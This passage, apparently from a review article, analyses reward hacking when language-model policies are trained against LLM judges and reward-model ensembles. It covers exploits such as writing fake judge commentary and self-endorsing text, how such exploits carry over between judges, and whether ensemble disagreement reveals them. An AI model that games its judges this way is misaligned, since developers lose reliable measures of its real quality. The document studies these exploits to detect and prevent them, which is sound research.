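Wang tested whether the time a policy takes to exploit its judge depends on the capability gap between them or on the judge's own ability. A 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over its 0.5-billion-parameter policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over its 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Yet the first policy reached Wang's threshold for hacking in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the second. A second comparison of this kind gave the same result. This counts against the gap explanation, but Wang had only 12 combinations of judge and policy and could not separate the two explanations statistically.

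The judge's ability had a clearer effect on the extent of the hacking. Wang measured this as in the last column of the self-play table, by the increase in accepted wrong answers as a share of the largest possible increase. The share was smaller for the larger judge in each of three families, but size was a poor predictor across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training also tended to be hacked less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between the two measures.

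In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used larger models from Google DeepMind, training a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Reward hacking began sooner when they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words. This result fits either explanation, because weakening the judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap between it and the policy.

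The Gemini policy's most common exploit was to write passages that looked like the judge's own commentary. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy, trained against Qwen judges, and Rentschler and Roberts' policy also wrote text endorsing their own responses. Similar exploits therefore appeared in three separate training runs with different models, which suggests a weakness common to many LLM judges. Zhou cites research in which strong judges approved trivial fixed strings, so such weaknesses can exist before any training.

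### What makes an exploit carry over

Some exploits in Wang's experiments, however, hardly carried over. A Llama judge with 3 billion parameters scored wrong answers that had deceived the Qwen judges. It accepted answers learned against the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges more often than ordinary wrong answers, by 7% to 36% of the possible increase, though some of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter runs were correct. For answers learned against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the figure was 5% with one policy and −18% with the other, which means the Llama judge accepted the second policy's answers less often than ordinary wrong answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, too, only some of the small judges led to exploits that worked on the gold judge.

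Shared training data partly explains why reward models make the same mistakes, since models with different pretraining gave lower scores to one another's chosen summaries. But in Zhou's main run, a Gemma judge was more vulnerable to the Qwen policy's errors than a larger Qwen judge was. Learning from the same labels isn't enough to make exploits carry over. Liu and colleagues' small judges all learned from the gold judge's verdicts, yet most of the exploits they encouraged didn't work on the gold judge. No experiment here used judges with entirely separate pretraining data, so shared web text may still matter.

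Two 8-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold judge equally well, at 86.0, but only policies trained against the one that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning made gains that the gold judge partly confirmed. That small judge may have picked up the gold judge's way of reaching a verdict, including its weaknesses. This does not directly explain why the exploit worked on GPT-4.1, since neither small judge had learned from GPT-4.1. But the gold judge and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses.

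The blatant exploit required longer training, but carry-over between judges in general did not. In the reasoning-judge runs, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, presumably once the policy had found its deceptive strategy. Policies trained for as many steps against the other judges found nothing that worked on the gold judge. Zhou's policies needed at most 96 updates in each of two rounds for carry-over to occur, because plausible wrong answers were common in their output from the start.

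Alternatively, a policy may learn only the easiest exploit its judge will accept. Wang's weakest Qwen judge ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the policy had little to gain from making its answers more convincing. A stricter judge rewards only more convincing answers, which are more likely to convince other judges too. Liu and colleagues found that policies reached high rewards faster when the judge reasoned less, which also fits this explanation. It is still a conjecture, because no experiment has varied only how hard the judge is to deceive. If it is correct, a strict panel would prevent many exploits, but those that survived would carry over well to other judges, as they did when Zhou trained against three families at once.

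In Zhou's most encouraging result, the Qwen judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. The same model accepted 72% when it was told to recompute the answer and to reject it when uncertain. It could see the policy's answer in both cases. A Llama judge also improved, accepting 3.5%. This suggests that the exploits carried over largely because all the judges were assessing how convincing a finished solution looked. Judges from different developers can fail together because they do the same task in the same way, as with the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

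Zhou also trained a policy with the new procedure, in which the judge solves each problem without seeing the policy's answer and the policy is rewarded if the two answers match. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the policy's accuracy did not improve much. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Since this judge solved 93% of the problems, that could happen on at most about 7% of them. A panel of such judges would still share the kind of error that Kim and colleagues measured, but a policy could not increase it by writing more persuasively.

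The method requires a final answer that a program can compare, and a judge that can solve the problem. In a test on programming tasks, writing a solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse.

Kenton and colleagues trained the policy to also act as a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge gave its verdict. This method does not require the judge to solve the problem first. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they rewarded correct answers directly. But the critic was also optimizing against the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so they limited its critiques to 150 words or fewer.

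## Whether disagreement reveals exploitation

Disagreement among an ensemble's members might warn of exploitation, and measuring it requires no extra scoring because the members already score each response. If the members scored exploits differently, a developer could watch the spread of scores and stop training when it rose. Errors that all members share equally do not change the spread, so it can reveal only some exploitation. How much it can reveal depends on the reward that the policy maximizes.

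### Training against one reward model

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how well reward models agreed while a policy trained against one of them. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries of each Reddit post in the validation set and calculated the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation is 1 if two models put the summaries in the same order and averages 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation fell during training, most under a weak KL penalty. It was also substantially lower between models with different pretraining than between models with the same pretraining.

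The policy had apparently moved to summaries on which the other reward models also disagreed among themselves. If the averages cover all 25 models, the one in use appears in only 8% of the pairs, so its disagreement with the others probably doesn't explain the whole fall in agreement.

Part of the fall in agreement may come from the policy's responses becoming more alike, which training tends to cause even without exploitation. Small errors can then reorder five summaries of nearly equal quality. Suppose the shared part of two models' scores has variance 3 across the five summaries, and each model's own part has variance 1. Their correlation is then 0.75. If training shrinks the shared variance to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5, although the two models' scores for a typical summary are no further apart than before. This explanation doesn't apply to the best-of-$n$ results, where the other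 models gave the chosen summaries lower scores.

### Training against the mean of an ensemble

Disagreement can also rise when the whole ensemble supplies the reward, as it did when Coste and colleagues trained policies on the mean of five members' scores.

Such a rise does not prove that only some members were fooled. In the earlier example of five reward models that all favor length by slightly different amounts, extra length raises the mean and the spread together. It is more informative to compare the two increases, starting from a response that all five judges score equally:

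| Change in the response | Rise in mean score | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge overrates it by 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| It is ten units longer, and all five reward length | 5.0 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| It is better by 5, and all five notice | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

A large ratio points to one failed judge. A small ratio may mean either a shared error or a real improvement. In practice, judges would give a real improvement slightly different scores, so the last two rows would look much the same.

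Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that disagreement accompanies hacking, in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They first trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and varied how tightly each copy was held to its starting point. They then trained each copy on GSM8K math problems against the mean of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on a different random resample of one preference dataset. They measured true accuracy with exact checks of the answers.

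| Strength of the constraint | Hacking damage | Mean disagreement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Damage and disagreement rise in the same order across the three runs, and Sahoo and colleagues write that the policy quickly found responses that fooled some members but not all. They give no scores for individual members to support this. The matching order could also be chance, since three values fall into a predicted order one time in six. Between the second run and the third, damage more than tripled while disagreement rose by only 3%, so a developer monitoring disagreement would have seen almost no change. Sahoo and colleagues describe the correlation between disagreement and hacking over the course of each run only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest".

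The damage measure is a bigger problem. Sahoo and colleagues divide the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtract the second ratio from the first, and add up the positive differences over the run. A starting value near zero makes a ratio enormous. In the run with the weakest constraint, the difference reached −3 million. A first batch with no correct answers would explain that figure, because the formula would then divide by about 0.00000012, turning a later accuracy of 36% into a ratio of 3 million. The difference was mostly negative in these runs. By the paper's definition, that is the opposite of hacking, yet Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as the reward overestimating performance. It is therefore unclear how much reward hacking occurred in the runs.

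The three reward models came from one family and one dataset, so they presumably shared errors, but the experiment could not count those errors. The most constrained policy's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the least constrained policy's (a cosine distance of about 0.163 compared with 0.175), yet the reward models disagreed more about them. If this side result holds up, disagreement may not simply measure how unfamiliar a response is.

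### When the reward already depends on agreement

A conservative aggregation rule changes how to interpret the spread in members' scores, because training then favors responses on which the members agree. In the runs by Coste and colleagues, a variance penalty kept the spread nearly flat, but policies trained without a KL penalty still overoptimized, so a flat spread does little to rule out exploitation.

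The best evidence that disagreement can shrink during exploitation comes from Zhou's self-play experiments, in which three judges from different families all had to accept an answer. Before training, one of the judges accepted 76% of the policy's wrong answers and all three accepted 44%, so they must have been split on at least 32%. After training against the panel, all three accepted 73%, so they could have been split on at most 27%. The figures from before training come from the full test set and the later one from 128 questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But a developer who took unanimity as reassurance would have grown more confident as the judges accepted more wrong answers.

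Other evidence of low disagreement on shared hacks is mostly indirect. Eisenstein and colleagues infer it mainly from the hacks that survived their ensembles, and Rentschler and Roberts from what their policy wrote after the four-judge panel failed. Neither group tracked the spread of scores as the exploit developed. Training a policy against an ensemble with a known shared error, while recording every member's score and an exact measure of quality, would settle much of the question and would not be hard to do.

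### Reducing the reward where members disagree

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports that acting on disagreement nearly eliminates exploitation. The method scores an action by

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of five estimates of the action's value, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the rewards that three simulated annotators assign. With the published settings ($\lambda = 2$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$), the denominator is just $1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h$.

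The main tests use agents that move around a small grid, not language models. The grid has a goal worth 10 points and a trap that gives 4 points but counts against the true objective. The table shows how often agents entered the trap at the end of training.

| Method | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Both kinds of disagreement measured but not used | 13.5 |
| Discount for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
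| Discount for disagreement among value estimates only | 4 |
| Both discounts | 0 |

On a larger grid with three traps, the full method cut visits by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274.

These results depend heavily on how the annotators behave at the trap. Singha scripted one to give stable estimates near the true value, one to rate the trap as moderately attractive and one to score it erratically. They therefore disagree at the trap by design, and no error is common to all three. The five value estimates learn from the same reward, so they differ mainly while the agent has little experience of the trap. With enough visits, all five would learn that the trap's reward is 4 points.

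The theory similarly assumes that the expected error is bounded by a function that rises with disagreement. A proof that learning converges doesn't help, since it shows only that the agent settles on some policy, not that the policy is good. Singha acknowledges that value estimates can reach "spurious agreement" on a misleading reward and offers the annotators as the remedy, which works only if they don't make the same mistake.

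The published figures also need checking. Singha defines the alignment gap as the absolute difference between observed and true return. On the small grid these are 9.1 and −4.0, so the gap should be 13.1, but the paper reports 3.2. In a simulated walking task, the main evidence of exploitation is that other agents earned returns of about 350, well above the 110 that the paper treats as proper walking.

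Anyone adapting the formula to reward models would first have to set the zero point. Dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so disagreement raises the score of any response with a negative mean. A response with a mean of −4 scores −4 when the members agree and −1 when their disagreement makes the denominator 4. The paper's guarantees cover only positive values, but reward models often give negative scores.

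### How closely disagreement can track error

*POETS* (2026) provides better evidence that disagreement can be informative. It trains an ensemble of policies to design molecules, and each policy implies its own estimate of the reward. The benchmarks include an oracle, a scoring function treated as the ground truth. For three biological targets, the ensemble's variance correlated with its squared error at 0.47, 0.50 and 0.47.

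These values are close to the highest possible. Let $v$ be the variance that the ensemble reports for a response, and suppose it is exactly right, so that the error $e$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v$. Then

$$\mathrm{Corr}(e^2, v) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{3\,\mathrm{Var}(v) + 2\,\mathbb{E}[v]^2}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt 3} \approx 0.577.$$

Even a perfect variance predicts only the typical size of an error, and the rest is chance.

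The same formula shows the effect of shared error, which the ensemble's variance does not reflect. Adding an independent shared error of variance $s$ to every response replaces $\mathbb{E}[v]$ with $\mathbb{E}[v] + s$. If the mean and standard deviation of $v$ are both 1, the correlation is 0.45 without shared error, 0.30 with $s = 1$ and 0.14 with $s = 4$. As $s$ grows, disagreement still identifies the responses with large member-specific errors, but those errors account for a smaller share of the total error.

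The molecule experiments probably contain little of the shared error that human labels introduce, because the ensemble estimates the oracle itself. This may partly explain why the values exceed 0.36, Gleave and Irving's best result with text, though theirs was a rank correlation, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

### Using disagreement to choose what to label

A developer might still use disagreement to choose which responses to send to human raters, a practice known as active learning. Gleave and Irving tried two versions. In one, they picked an ensemble member at random and selected the item it gave the highest reward. In the other, they selected the comparisons on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most.

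The second rule is meant to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If every member gives the first summary a 50% chance of being preferred, the variance is zero and the raters are probably divided. If half the members give it 5% and half give it 95%, the variance is about 0.20, and a label should help show which half is wrong. The rule is sensible in principle, but on human comparisons neither version was significantly better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving think this is probably because their ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

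In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with three rounds of DPO, either on the prompts that divided the judges most or on an equal number of random prompts. A held-out judge scored the policy trained on the divisive prompts higher with all three training seeds, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the results are compatible with a useful gain, no effect or a small loss. Their exact test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.25 with only three seeds, so even a large, consistent gain would not have been significant.

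The ensemble's mean score also labeled the preference pairs in both groups. Asking a person to judge the responses that the judges disagree on adds information that averaging the same scores again does not. Afrin and Shihab describe further controls for length, initial score and the size of the training updates but ran none of them, so even a clear gain might have come from choosing longer or harder prompts.

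Neither method targets errors that all ensemble members share. If a shared exploit appears in 10% of responses, a random sample of 100 will contain about ten examples, but the 100 responses with the most disagreement may contain none. A developer who uses disagreement to choose which responses to label should therefore keep part of the labeling budget for randomly chosen ones.

### Repairing the errors that disagreement finds

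*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement to improve the reward model before the policy can exploit it. The method searches with an ensemble for low-quality responses that the reward model overrates, then adds them to the reward model's training data. Policies trained with the improved reward model were significantly more stable and performed better.

Disagreement is well suited to this search, which doesn't have to find every error to be useful, because the policy can no longer exploit the errors it finds and corrects. However, the search takes about three times as much compute as ordinary training, and the paper acknowledges that it may miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

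If repairing the ensemble removes mainly errors specific to individual members, a larger share of the remaining errors will be common to all of them. The repaired ensemble is safer, but low disagreement among its members is even weaker evidence than before that a response is good.

### Reading the signal during training

Developers first need to remove differences of scale between the models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* does this for ten reward models by taking the variance across models of $r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2)$, the difference between model $i$'s scores for two responses to the same prompt. The subtraction cancels each model's arbitrary constant. The threshold for an alarm should also stay fixed, for instance at a level of disagreement that few of the starting policy's responses exceed. If the rule instead flags the 10% of responses with the most disagreement in each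 batch, the number of alarms won't rise as the scores diverge.

A response above the disagreement threshold is worth reading. One judge may have failed, or the prompt may be hard. Afrin and Shihab warn that automatically deleting all such responses can remove difficult cases while keeping those on which every judge is confidently wrong.

If disagreement stays low, a developer has learned very little about safety and needs information from outside the ensemble. The Gaussian model gives an idea of how much different sources would add. Suppose five judges with an error correlation of 0.5 choose the best of 32 responses, and the winner is overrated by 0.98 on average, as in the theory section. An outside judge makes some of the same errors, so it reveals only part of this:

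| Source of information | Its average error on the winner | Overstatement revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the five | – | 0 |
| A sixth judge, correlation 0.5 with each | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| A judge with correlation 0.2 with each | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| An anchor with independent errors | 0 | 0.98 |

A sixth judge of the same kind is a poor check because averaging has already removed most of the errors it could expose. If the policy had been trained against only one judge, this extra judge would have revealed half of the overstatement. So the better an ensemble is, the more a held-out judge must differ from its members to be useful.

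Afrin and Shihab recommend plotting the judges' disagreement against error as measured by an independent anchor, and looking for responses with low disagreement and high error. The judges share these errors, so their disagreement doesn't reveal them. A learned judge may not be independent enough to serve as the anchor, since some exploits in earlier experiments also worked on judges that had no part in training. A program can check responses to tasks with exact answers. Other tasks need human labels, and the developer should choose the responses to label at random instead of picking the ones the judges disagree on.
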